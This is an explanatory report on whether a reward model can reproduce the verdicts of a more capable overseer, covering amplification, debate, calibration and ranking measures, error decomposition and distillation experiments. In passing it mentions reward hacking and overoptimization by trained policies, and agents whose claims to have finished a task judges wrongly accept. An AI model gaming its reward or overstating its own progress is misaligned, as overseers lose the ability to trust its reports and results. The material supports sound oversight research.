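# Whether a reward model can match the verdicts of an overseer more capable than itself

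## Background: strong overseers and the reward models trained on their verdicts

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores the outputs of another model so that developers can use the scores to train it. Chatbots and coding assistants need such scores because most requests have no answer key, and no program can check whether an essay is persuasive or a travel plan sensible. Developers therefore collect judgements of sample answers, from people or other AI systems, and train the reward model to predict them. The model being trained on these scores, called the policy, then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm makes the policy more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and when the judgements come from people it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

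The overseer is the person, model or combination of them whose judgement counts as the standard, and a verdict is the overseer's judgement of one answer or one pair of answers. A person can fairly judge answers to everyday requests, but often needs help to judge a proposed transit network, a long proof or a change to a large codebase. Since 2018 researchers have proposed ways to build a stronger overseer, mainly by letting a person consult many model calls or listen to models argue before judging. The reward model then has to predict, quickly and with little compute, the verdicts of an overseer more capable than itself.

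### How a reward model learns from verdicts

One reason to train a separate reward model is to save human labour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits training into learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, and learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that a person could rarely give feedback on every one. Instead, the person judges a sample, and the reward model extends those judgements to the rest.

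Most reward models start from a language model that already predicts text well. Lambert (2025) describes the usual design in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the answer's last token (a word or a piece of one) into a single number, which is the score. This takes one forward pass, meaning the question and answer go through the network once. A model of this kind is called a scalar reward model. A generative reward model writes out some reasoning before it gives a score.

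Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the verdict. Two losses are usual. Where the overseer gives each answer a score $s$, the loss is the squared error:

$$L = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

If the overseer gave 4 and the model predicted 2.5, the loss is 2.25. Where the overseer only picks the better of two answers, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the overseer prefers $y_c$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

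$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When the response the overseer preferred scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. When the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a single score from a pairwise reward model has no meaning on its own. For verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", developers commonly use the closely related cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to output the probability of "correct".

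The choice between the two main losses seems to matter only modestly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate and compare the same answers, then used the same 70-billion-parameter base model to train reward models on each kind of verdict. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in which one answer is known to be better, the model that predicted helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% and the plain pairwise model 91.5%. A pairwise model that started from the ratings model and gave more weight to strong preferences reached 93.7%. Ratings and comparisons carry somewhat different information, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where they had given both the same helpfulness rating.

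Neither loss includes any information about how the overseer reached the verdict. A label from an annotator's quick impression and a label from an hour of assisted checking both enter the formula as one number or one choice. The reward model has to do without that checking or find some substitute for it.

### Building a stronger overseer: amplification and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human expert $H$ breaks a question too hard to answer alone into subquestions, puts each one to a copy of a model $X$, and combines the answers. This arrangement is called $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. In the paper's example, the expert compares two designs for a public transit system. One copy of $X$ compares how useful the designs would be, another compares their total cost, and another searches for risks.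 Each of these questions can be split further, for instance into questions about likely usage or maintenance costs over time. The expert weighs the results and chooses a design. The division of labour can be inefficient, as long as it produces a better answer than one copy of $X$ gives by itself.

In the paper's experiments, $X$ then learned to imitate the combined system, and the cycle repeated with the improved $X$. The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. With this method, $X$ learned the puzzles nearly as fast as with ordinary training on correct answers. The method needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The paper makes clear that these results are not evidence about whether people can break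 real problems into pieces.

A model can learn from an amplified overseer either by imitating it or by using it as a judge. In the second case, the policy writes two answers, the person asks subquestions about both, and the person's choice becomes a pairwise verdict. Christiano and his co-authors expected that many important applications would learn a reward function from the amplified system in this way. Leike and colleagues built their proposal, recursive reward modeling, around that step. In their example, the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft is impractical, so an assistant model summarises the plot, checks the grammar and traces how the characters develop, and the person judges the novel with that help. A reward model learns from those assisted judgements and is used to train the model that writes the novel. The assistant is trained the same way on its own, simpler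 task.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another way to strengthen the judge. Two copies of a model receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a limit. A judge reads the exchange and names the winner, and each copy is trained to win. For example, asked where to go on vacation, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob points out that expedited service takes only two weeks. If both sides make their strongest moves, the judge can decide from this one line of argument, without a full survey of beaches, climates and prices. In theory, a limited judge can settle a far larger class of questions this way than by checking answers alone. The method depends on the claim, which the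 paper treats as an empirical matter, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Evidence for that claim is uneven. In the original paper's small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. With language models, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but that results were mixed on tasks without such a gap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems under a weaker judge. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic arguing against each solution and 72.6% without one. The gain is small, though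 accuracy also held at its peak with the critic and declined without it. Debate therefore makes a judge a stronger overseer in some settings and barely does so in others, so asking how well a reward model copies a debate judge makes sense only where debate improves the judge's verdicts.

The two methods can also be combined. The online proposal *Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes having amplified systems debate each other, then training the model on both who wins and how closely its answers match those of the amplified system.

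### Three ways an overseer can be stronger

"Stronger" can refer to several advantages, and researchers have built experiments around each. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists examples: tasks that need expert knowledge, debaters larger than their judge, extra reasoning tokens or tools for one side, and texts that the judge cannot see. These examples fall into three kinds of advantage.

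The overseer may be more capable because it knows more. A larger model stores more facts and better judgement in its parameters, and a specialist recognises a faulty circuit diagram at a glance when a generalist does not. Such a verdict may take the overseer no more steps than it would take a weaker judge.

The overseer may compute more than the reward model before it judges. Amplification with copies of one model is the clearest example, because every copy has the same parameters and the combined system's gains come from working through more steps. Conversely, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and holding its replies under fifty words. Its verdicts became much less reliable over training, although the underlying model was the same.

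The overseer may also have information that is not in the answer, such as search results, the output of a program it ran, or a document. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave debaters this kind of advantage over the judge. Both debaters could read a short story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

In practice these advantages come together. A person checking a report with a search engine and several model calls has all three, and a transit planner with a team of assistants has at least two. But each advantage leaves the reward model without something different. More parameters or more verdicts to learn from might make up for missing knowledge, but in general neither lets a single forward pass carry out a long calculation. If the overseer looked up a figure in a database, a reward model that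 reads only the question and the answer can't see that figure. It can match the verdict only when the answer's wording or its own knowledge happens to reveal it.

### Why developers distil the verdicts

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. To distill an overseer's verdicts, developers run the overseer on a sample of answers, train a reward model on its verdicts, and use the reward model to score all other answers. The motive is to avoid the cost of running the overseer on every answer.

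*PAIR* (2026), a paper on reward models for agents that work over many turns, describes a typical production-scale setup as having batches of 32 prompts with 8 attempts at each. That makes 256 answers per training step and 128,000 over 500 steps. The paper counts about 770,000 scores because it scores every turn of every attempt. The estimate of a judge's computation uses the setup of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who sampled eight separate judge replies per answer. In their run without a critic, replies began at about 3,000 words each. Eight of them come to 24,000 words, or about 32,000 tokens, and a language model needs one forward pass for each token it writes. A scalar reward model needs one pass per answer, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). *Think Twice* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason, reports that a 7-billion-parameter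 scalar model takes 0.015 seconds. The table also includes a person who spends five minutes on each debate. The five minutes and the ratio of tokens to words are assumptions.

| Illustrative calculation: who gives the score | Per answer | For 128,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1 forward pass | about half an hour, one after another |
| Debate judge, eight replies of 3,000 words | about 32,000 forward passes | about 4 billion forward passes |
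| Person reading each debate for five minutes | 5 minutes | about 10,700 hours |

The debate takes thousands of times as many passes as the reward model, even with the judge's later 500-word replies. This count exaggerates the difference in arithmetic, because one pass over a finished answer processes all its tokens together, while each pass during writing adds a single token. For a 1,000-token answer, the judge does perhaps thirty or forty times as much arithmetic as the reward model. Measured gaps for a single reply can be smaller still. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that generative reward models are about five times slower than scalar ones in fairly controlled comparisons, and warns that even a moderate overhead per call can become a bottleneck when training makes so many calls.

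Distilling a small judge model saves resources, but a well-funded developer can do without it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran their judge live on every answer instead. Distillation is nearly unavoidable when a person gives the verdicts, or when an amplified overseer makes hundreds of calls for each one. A human judge would need more than five years of full-time work for a single modest training run, as the table's human judge row shows.

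### Predicting the debate or judging it

Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to read debates and judge them in place of the human, because human time is expensive. They proposed showing the same debate to the model and the human to see how closely their verdicts match. They argued that if judging a debate is easier than debating, the model could match the human well while being less capable than the debaters and training on fewer examples. Arnesen and colleagues built a similar judge by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts about debate transcripts, and used its confidence in each side as the reward. This saves human time, but the debaters still have to write a debate for every answer that receives a score.

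Developers can save compute by dropping the debate from most of training. They run debates on a sample of answers, record who won, and train a reward model to predict the outcome from the question and answer alone. This model is as fast as any other scalar reward model, but Irving's reason for optimism no longer applies to it. In the vacation example, a judge that reads the debate sees the passport objection and only has to decide whether it holds. A reward model that sees only the question and the answer "Bali" must identify the passport problem itself or have learned from earlier verdicts that similar answers tend to lose. The literature uses the term "reward model" for both arrangements, although the answer-only version has a much harder task.

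Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a reward function that rewards only the intended behaviour exists in principle whenever that behaviour is possible. In practice, the reward model must also have enough capacity to represent that function, learn it from a feasible number of verdicts, and generalise correctly to answers that no overseer has judged. All three get harder when the verdicts come from an overseer with more knowledge, computation or information than the reward model has. How much of such a verdict can the reward model reproduce, for which kinds of answer, and what happens to a policy trained on the imperfect copy?

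## What it means to match a verdict

How closely a reward model can match an overseer's verdicts depends on how the match is measured. Researchers use at least four measures, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four senses of matching

Fidelity is how often the reward model agrees with the overseer. To measure it, a developer collects the overseer's verdicts on a set of answers, converts the reward model's score for each answer into a verdict (say, "approve" when the score is above 0.5) and counts the matches.

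Calibration treats the score as a probability. Write $V=1$ when the overseer approves an answer and $V=0$ when it rejects one. A reward model $r$ is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P\big(V=1 \mid r(x,y)=p\big) = p$$

so that the overseer approves 70% of the answers that score 0.7. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, which Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) set out in *Know What You Don't Know*. The developer groups answers into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that were in fact good, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies the same measure to pairwise verdicts, where the probability is that the overseer prefers one answer to the other.

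Ranking concerns answers to the same question. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. With the overseer's rating $v$ as the standard, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(v(x,y)-v(x,y')\big)\big\}\Big]$$

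To test whether agreement survives training, the developer applies the same formulas for fidelity, calibration or ranking to the answers that the policy writes after it has trained on the scores.

Two invented reward models show that a model can do well on fidelity and calibration but fail to rank answers to the same question, or the reverse. An overseer judges ten answers to an easy question and ten to a hard one, and approves nine of the easy batch and one of the hard batch. Reward model A gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. With a cut-off of 0.5, its fidelity is 90%, and its calibration is exact. But reinforcement learning favours answers that score above the policy's average for that question, so a policy trained on A's identical scores would learn nothing. Reward model B gives 0.4 to each of the ten approved answers and 0.3 to each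 of the ten rejected ones. It ranks the answers perfectly, but its calibration is poor, and its fidelity is only 50% because every score falls below the cut-off.

Park and colleagues make both points in general terms. Any increasing transformation of the true probabilities keeps the ranking but changes the calibration. A model that returns the overall average for every input gets a calibration error of zero, because all its predictions fall into one bin. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration of real reward models correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with their benchmark accuracy. They also prove that a model can be calibrated on parts of a ranking, such as pairs, but miscalibrated on the full ordering.

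### The best possible score is an average verdict

The usual training losses lead towards calibration. Suppose that 100 answers look alike to a reward model, meaning that everything it can compute from the question and the answer comes out the same for all of them. It has to give all 100 a single score $s$. The overseer, which has heard a debate about each answer, approves 68. The average squared loss is then

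$$0.68\,(1-s)^2 + 0.32\,s^2 = (s-0.68)^2 + 0.2176$$

No score can bring the loss below 0.2176, and the loss reaches that value only at $s=0.68$. A score of 1 would cost 0.32 and a score of 0.5 would cost 0.25. In general, let $c$ stand for everything the reward model can compute about an answer, and let $m(c)$ be the average verdict on answers that share the same $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-V)^2 \mid c\big] = \big(s-m(c)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(V\mid c)$$

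The variance does not depend on the score, so the best score is $m(c)$.

Log loss gives the same result. Its average over the group is $-m\ln s-(1-m)\ln(1-s)$, with slope $-m/s+(1-m)/(1-s)$, which is zero only at $s=m$. With pairwise verdicts, the best gap between two scores makes the Bradley–Terry probability equal to the share of comparisons that the preferred answer wins. That works as long as one score per answer can express the overseer's preferences, which is impossible if the overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

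Trained models seem to behave roughly this way. Park and colleagues describe the output of process reward models, which score a solution step by step, as close to the conditional mean, $m(c)$ above.

The reward model that gives 0.68 to all 100 answers is calibrated on them because the overseer approved 68. It agrees with the overseer on 68% of the answers but cannot rank any approved answer above a rejected one. A much weaker reward model can therefore be calibrated, at least in principle and on the kind of answers it trained on, however capable the overseer is. The same is not guaranteed for fidelity or ranking, because both require the reward model to tell answers apart.

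### Where the error comes from

The 32 rejections among those 100 answers could have different causes, with different remedies. Let $\bar v(x,y)$ be the average verdict the overseer would give if it judged the same answer many times. Let $f^*$ be the best reward model of a given kind, for example the best scalar reward model of a given size, and let $\hat r$ be the one that the developer actually trained. Its expected squared error on new verdicts is

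$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-V)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(V-\bar v)^2\big]}_{\text{noise in the verdict}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-\bar v)^2\big]}_{\text{limit of this kind of model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-\bar v)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-\bar v)^2\big]}_{\text{shortfall from data and training}}$$

Suppose 70 of the 100 answers are sound and 30 contain a flaw that only a debate reveals. The overseer is slightly erratic and approves a sound answer 95% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time. That produces the 68 approvals, 66.5 from the sound answers and 1.5 from the flawed ones. The noise is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ for each answer. The best reward model that cannot see the flaw gives every answer 0.68, while the average verdict is 0.95 for sound answers and 0.05 for flawed ones, which adds 0.1701. If imperfect training leaves the actual score at 0.78,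 that adds another 0.01, for a total of 0.2276.

Training on more verdicts, or for longer, can remove only the 0.01. Running the overseer several times on each answer and averaging its verdicts reduces the 0.0475. Reducing the 0.1701 requires a different kind of reward model, such as one that is larger, reasons before it scores, or reads the debate. In practice a developer sees only the total error and has to work out which part is largest.

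Noise is the easiest part to measure, because the developer can run the overseer twice on the same answers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of whether a computer-using agent had completed its task. Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its sampling, flipped 6–9% of the verdicts. In the example above, two runs of the overseer would differ on slightly more, 9.5% of answers. This noise also limits fidelity, because even a reward model that perfectly separated sound answers from flawed ones would agree with a single run of the overseer on only 95% of answers. A fidelity of 93% is therefore close to the maximum for this overseer, though it would be mediocre for one that never varied.

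### Fidelity is not accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is how often its verdicts are correct, and its fidelity is how often they agree with the overseer's. If the overseer is right on 90% of answers and the reward model on 95%, the two must disagree on at least 5%, so a reward model that improves on its overseer cannot fully match it. A reward model can improve on its overseer when the overseer's errors are random, because training averages them out. For example, if the overseer errs at random on one answer in twenty, a reward model that could separate sound answers from flawed ones would learn to score the sound ones at 0.95. It would then approve all of them and be right every time.

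Systematic errors do not average out. Among the judges that Sun and colleagues tested, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, largely because the judges accepted an agent's claim to have finished. A reward model that accurately copied such a judge would learn the same leniency.

This distinction came up early in research on distillation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained small "student" networks to copy the output probabilities of "teacher" networks and measured how often both gave the same top answer. In an easy case, the copying worked almost perfectly. The teacher was a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 84–86% accuracy, and a student of the same design agreed with it on over 99% of test images once the student had seen enough examples.

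Copying worked much less well with a larger network and a harder task, sorting small photographs into 100 classes. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle match the teacher exactly, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images even with the largest training set. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added synthetic images, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

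The results changed when the teacher was an ensemble, several networks whose predictions the researchers averaged. This is closer to having a strong overseer, because the ensemble was clearly more accurate than any single student. With three networks in the ensemble, students with higher fidelity were slightly more accurate. But no training method reached more than 86% agreement with a five-network ensemble, and the most faithful students were always the best calibrated but not always the most accurate.

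Agreement rates also need a control. Stanton and colleagues point out that two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, while models with accuracies of 55% and 95% can agree on at most 60%. The 75% model would look like the better copy of the 95% model even if neither had been trained to copy it. They therefore measured how often each teacher agreed with students of a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so a large part of the agreement came from both models being right.

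The researchers then looked for the cause. Making the students larger hardly helped, and using more or different training images helped only slightly. The students did not even match their teachers on the images they had trained on. In a simplified test, a network copying an identical one agreed with it on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the student's starting parameters were blended with enough of the teacher's final ones. In the error decomposition, almost the whole gap was shortfall from training, since the best model of that kind was the teacher itself. Low fidelity therefore does not prove that a reward model lacks the capacity to match a verdict.

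The exact percentages do not apply to reward models, because a yes-or-no verdict leaves far less room for disagreement than 100 classes. But Stanton and colleagues also saw low fidelity on a text task, judging whether film reviews were positive. Later work with language models provides indirect evidence of the same problem. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students' written answers more similar to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this similarity had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with how well the students performed. The evidence is indirect because the study compared the text of the answers, and two models can reach the same verdict in very different words.

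### Agreement after the policy has changed

All of these figures are averages over some set of answers, and training a policy changes the set. Suppose that a reward model agrees with the overseer on 99% of easy answers and on 50% of hard ones, which for yes-or-no verdicts is no better than tossing a coin. If 10% of the policy's answers are hard, overall agreement is

$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 94.1\%$$

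Once half of the policy's answers are hard, it is

$$0.5 \times 99\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 74.5\%$$

The reward model is the same in both cases, but its rate of disagreement has risen from 5.9% to 25.5%. A test on the original answers would still give 94.1% agreement.

Training is likely to cause such a shift because the reward model catches nearly every easy mistake, so training removes them from the policy's answers. The reward model can't tell good hard answers from bad ones, so training does nothing to remove the bad ones. Calibration can fail in the same way. The 100 look-alike answers scored 0.68 because 70 of them were sound. If the policy later writes 30 sound answers of that type for every 70 flawed ones, the overseer will approve 32% of them, but the reward model will still score them 0.68.

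Measurements also show a gap between easy and hard cases. The benchmark of Sun and colleagues has 1,019 agent runs with human labels, including a hard subset of 284, drawn mostly from runs on which the annotators had disagreed. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of the hard ones. A 9-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained mainly on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, was right on 86.1% and 60.2%. From these figures, accuracy on the other 735 runs works out to about 97.4% for the large judge and 96.1% for the small model. The small model therefore trailed by 1.3 points on the easier runs and 9.5 points on the hard ones. These figures are for accuracy rather than fidelity, but the gap would grow if a policy's runs came to resemble the hard subset.

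*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the decline in a toy problem. The policy chooses a point on a square, the true reward is a surface with many bumps, and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. The network ranked points accurately where the policy started, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model after 200,000 samples, with more weight on points the current policy was likely to choose, restored its accuracy near the policy. Three rounds of this brought the policy close to the best point, while the standard method stalled. The effect is easy to produce in a network this small, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not indicate how large the effect is in language models, where researchers call the same rise and fall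 overoptimization.

### Which sense matters for which use

Average fidelity matters most when the reward model replaces the overseer on a fixed pool of answers, for example to grade a test set or filter existing data. No model trains against the scores in these cases, so an agreement rate measured on a random sample from the pool stays valid.

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), an updated benchmark that tests ordering, reports that its scores strongly predict how well reward models do in best-of-N sampling. The method also does not change the model that writes the answers, but picking the top answer out of many favours answers that the reward model overrates.

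Calibration matters when someone acts on the score itself. For example, a developer might send every answer with a middling score back to the overseer, or use the score to decide how many attempts to make at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, Park and colleagues show that reaching at least one success with probability $C$ takes about $\ln(1-C)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts. For $C=95\%$ and a score of 0.7, that is three attempts. If the true probability is 0.4, six are necessary, and three attempts produce at least one success only 78% of the time. Park and colleagues found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, particularly with weaker models and unfamiliar, difficult problems. Even an accurate average is too high for many individual cases, so they retrained the output layer to predict a cautious lower estimate as well.

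Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a reward model. The model must rank answers to the same question correctly, including answers the policy writes later in training, and its scores must be far enough apart. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, training is slow, however well the model ranks them. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. In a simplified setting, training with a reward model that ranks perfectly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost everything wrongly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not help, because developers normally rescale them anyway. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters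 supported the theory.

The effect of an error also depends on which answer the reward model misjudges. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error does little harm if the answer scores below the policy's average anyway, or if the policy almost never writes it. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the policy started out strongly favouring the mediocre answer, correct scores left it stuck there for a long time, while wrongly scoring that answer at −1 moved it straight to the best one.

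They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and how much the language models improved was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Ignoring misrankings that should do no harm usually raised the correlation, but it remained weak. These tests used another reward model in place of the true reward, though the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the results. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared two reward models and found that the one that did better on an offline test gave worse results in training. *RewardBench 2* reports that whether the policy and reward model are derived from the same model is an important factor in training results.

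Robotics provides a counterexample. *RoboReward* (2026) trained vision-language models to predict rewards from videos of simulated robot tasks, and found a strong positive correlation between the models' accuracy on unseen episodes and the performance of policies trained on their rewards. The simulator supplied the true reward, and accuracy measured how close predictions were to it rather than whether they were in the right order, which may partly explain the difference. An offline score can therefore predict training results, but a developer can't assume that it will. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead when the policy's own answers differ from those in the benchmark. A safer test for reinforcement learning is to have the overseer judge new samples of the policy's answers at intervals during training, and to compare the reward model's ranking with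 those verdicts.

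## What a smaller reward model can reproduce

A strong overseer does extra work on every answer it judges, and much of that work gives the same result for many answers. A developer can have the overseer do this work once, while collecting verdicts, and training then stores the result in the reward model's parameters. This can happen when the overseer averages out its own random errors, follows a fixed procedure, corrects a known bias, or recalls knowledge.

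### Work that training can absorb

Averaging $N$ independent verdicts on the same answer divides the variance of the overseer's noise by $N$, so averaging 16 would cut the variance of 0.0475 in the earlier example to about 0.003. Without a reward model, the developer would have to run the overseer 16 times for every answer the policy writes. A scalar reward model needs only one forward pass per answer, however many overseer runs went into its labels.

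In the ScalePRM experiment, Rahman and colleagues labelled about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems with 16 runs each, or about a million runs. Their policy then wrote 16 solutions to each of 17,000 problems, or 272,000 per pass through the problems. The reward model saved them from judging each of those 16 times too, which would have taken another 4.4 million runs per pass.

A smaller reward model can in principle reproduce a fixed procedure, but only if the procedure is short or its steps can run in parallel, because a network has a fixed number of layers. Suppose an overseer always checks an answer for relevance, accuracy and clarity, one at a time, and adds up the results. No check depends on the outcome of another, so the reward model can in principle do all three in the same layers and combine the results in the last one, without the writing that makes the overseer slow.

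A smaller reward model can also reproduce an overseer's correction for a known bias. Many language models favour whichever of two answers comes first. An overseer can compensate by judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same. A reward model trained on those verdicts should not learn this preference, so it can judge each pair only once.

A reward model can recall a fact without extra steps, as the overseer usually can, if it learned the fact from its original training text or from earlier verdicts. When the overseer has to search for a fact every time, a reward model that has stored it can skip the search. But a small model can store fewer facts, and a fact that matters for only one answer in the training sample will rarely help it judge another.

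### A judging procedure cut to four tokens

The clearest experiment on a fixed procedure is *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The teacher could write intermediate text before answering, and the student learned to give the teacher's final answer without that text. Both started with identical parameters, so the student lacked only the teacher's extra computation.

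In the experiment closest to reward modelling, the teacher judged pairs of chatbot answers with a procedure called Branch-Solve-Merge. The teacher first lists up to five criteria that suit the question. Separate calls then score both answers from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and a final call combines the scores into a choice. The researchers ran this procedure on 19,672 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, judging every pair in both orders and discarding those where the winner changed. They used no human labels for training. The student learned to output only the verdict, which takes four tokens instead of the teacher's 2,100 or so.

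They then tested it on 273 new pairs from the same collection and on MT-bench, which has questions from eight fields and was not used in training. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people and how often it changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Tokens per verdict | OpenAssistant: agreement | OpenAssistant: changed | MT-bench: agreement | MT-bench: changed |
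|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat, direct verdict | 4 | 32.0% | 56.7% | 28.1% | 80.9% |
| Same model with Branch-Solve-Merge (teacher) | about 2,100 | 49.1% | 30.4% | 64.5% | 21.1% |
| Same model after distillation (student) | 4 | 58.4% | 12.2% | 72.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4, direct verdict | 4 | 44.7% | 35.5% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | about 600 | 48.7% | 28.2% | 73.8% | 16.2% |

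The student agreed with people more often than its teacher did, using about one five-hundredth of the tokens. Much of the gain probably came from reducing position bias. On MT-bench, the original model reversed four verdicts in five when the answers swapped positions, so it was hardly judging their content. The teacher's procedure reduced the reversals to about one in five. The student, which was trained only on verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, reduced them to one in eleven.

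These figures measure accuracy, or at least agreement with human judgement. Yu and colleagues did not report how often the student matched the teacher's verdict on new pairs, but the scores imply that the two differed on at least 9.3% of the OpenAssistant pairs.

The results by field on MT-bench are more surprising.

| MT-bench category | Teacher | Student | GPT-4, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
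| Writing | 63.08% | 70.77% | 65.38% |
| Reasoning | 64.65% | 70.71% | 78.79% |
| Mathematics | 61.67% | 76.95% | 73.33% |
| Humanities | 70.74% | 74.50% | 75.17% |
| Role-play | 65.64% | 68.92% | 69.94% |
| Coding | 70.63% | 74.34% | 78.57% |
| Extraction | 57.02% | 61.70% | 76.32% |
| Science and engineering | 76.19% | 79.59% | 75.51% |

The student did better than its teacher in every category, and its lead was largest in mathematics, even though it could not write out any working. A second student, which learned to write an explanation along with the verdict, reached only 67.78% in mathematics. The task was to pick the answer that people had preferred, which does not always require solving the problem. The same method failed to distil step-by-step arithmetic, so the student had probably learned to recognise good-looking solutions more consistently than its teacher, without learning to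 work them out.

The student still trailed GPT-4 in reasoning, coding and extraction. The gap was almost 15 points in extraction, where the teacher was weakest. The student recovered what the procedure added to Llama-2-70B-chat, but the procedure could not give that model abilities it lacked.

### When a vote helps the student

Yu and colleagues also tested distillation on three tasks in which the model answers questions instead of judging answers. The results help explain when a student outperforms its teacher.

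One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The teacher rephrased the question in one call and answered it in another, which raised accuracy from 30.0% to 44.5%. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, kept the one that won a majority vote and dropped questions without a winner. After training on 200 questions, the student got 98.0% right. A student trained without the vote reached 87.5%. A student trained on votes among the teacher's direct answers, without rephrasing, reached 69.5%.

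The vote probably helps so much here because right answers match each other, while wrong answers vary. An answer that wins a vote is therefore right far more often than a typical sample. Part of the gain may also come from learning the expected format, since the test counted only exact matches. The student was a poor copy of the teacher. Their accuracies were 98.0% and 44.5%, so the student could have agreed with a single run of the teacher on at most 46.5% of the questions.

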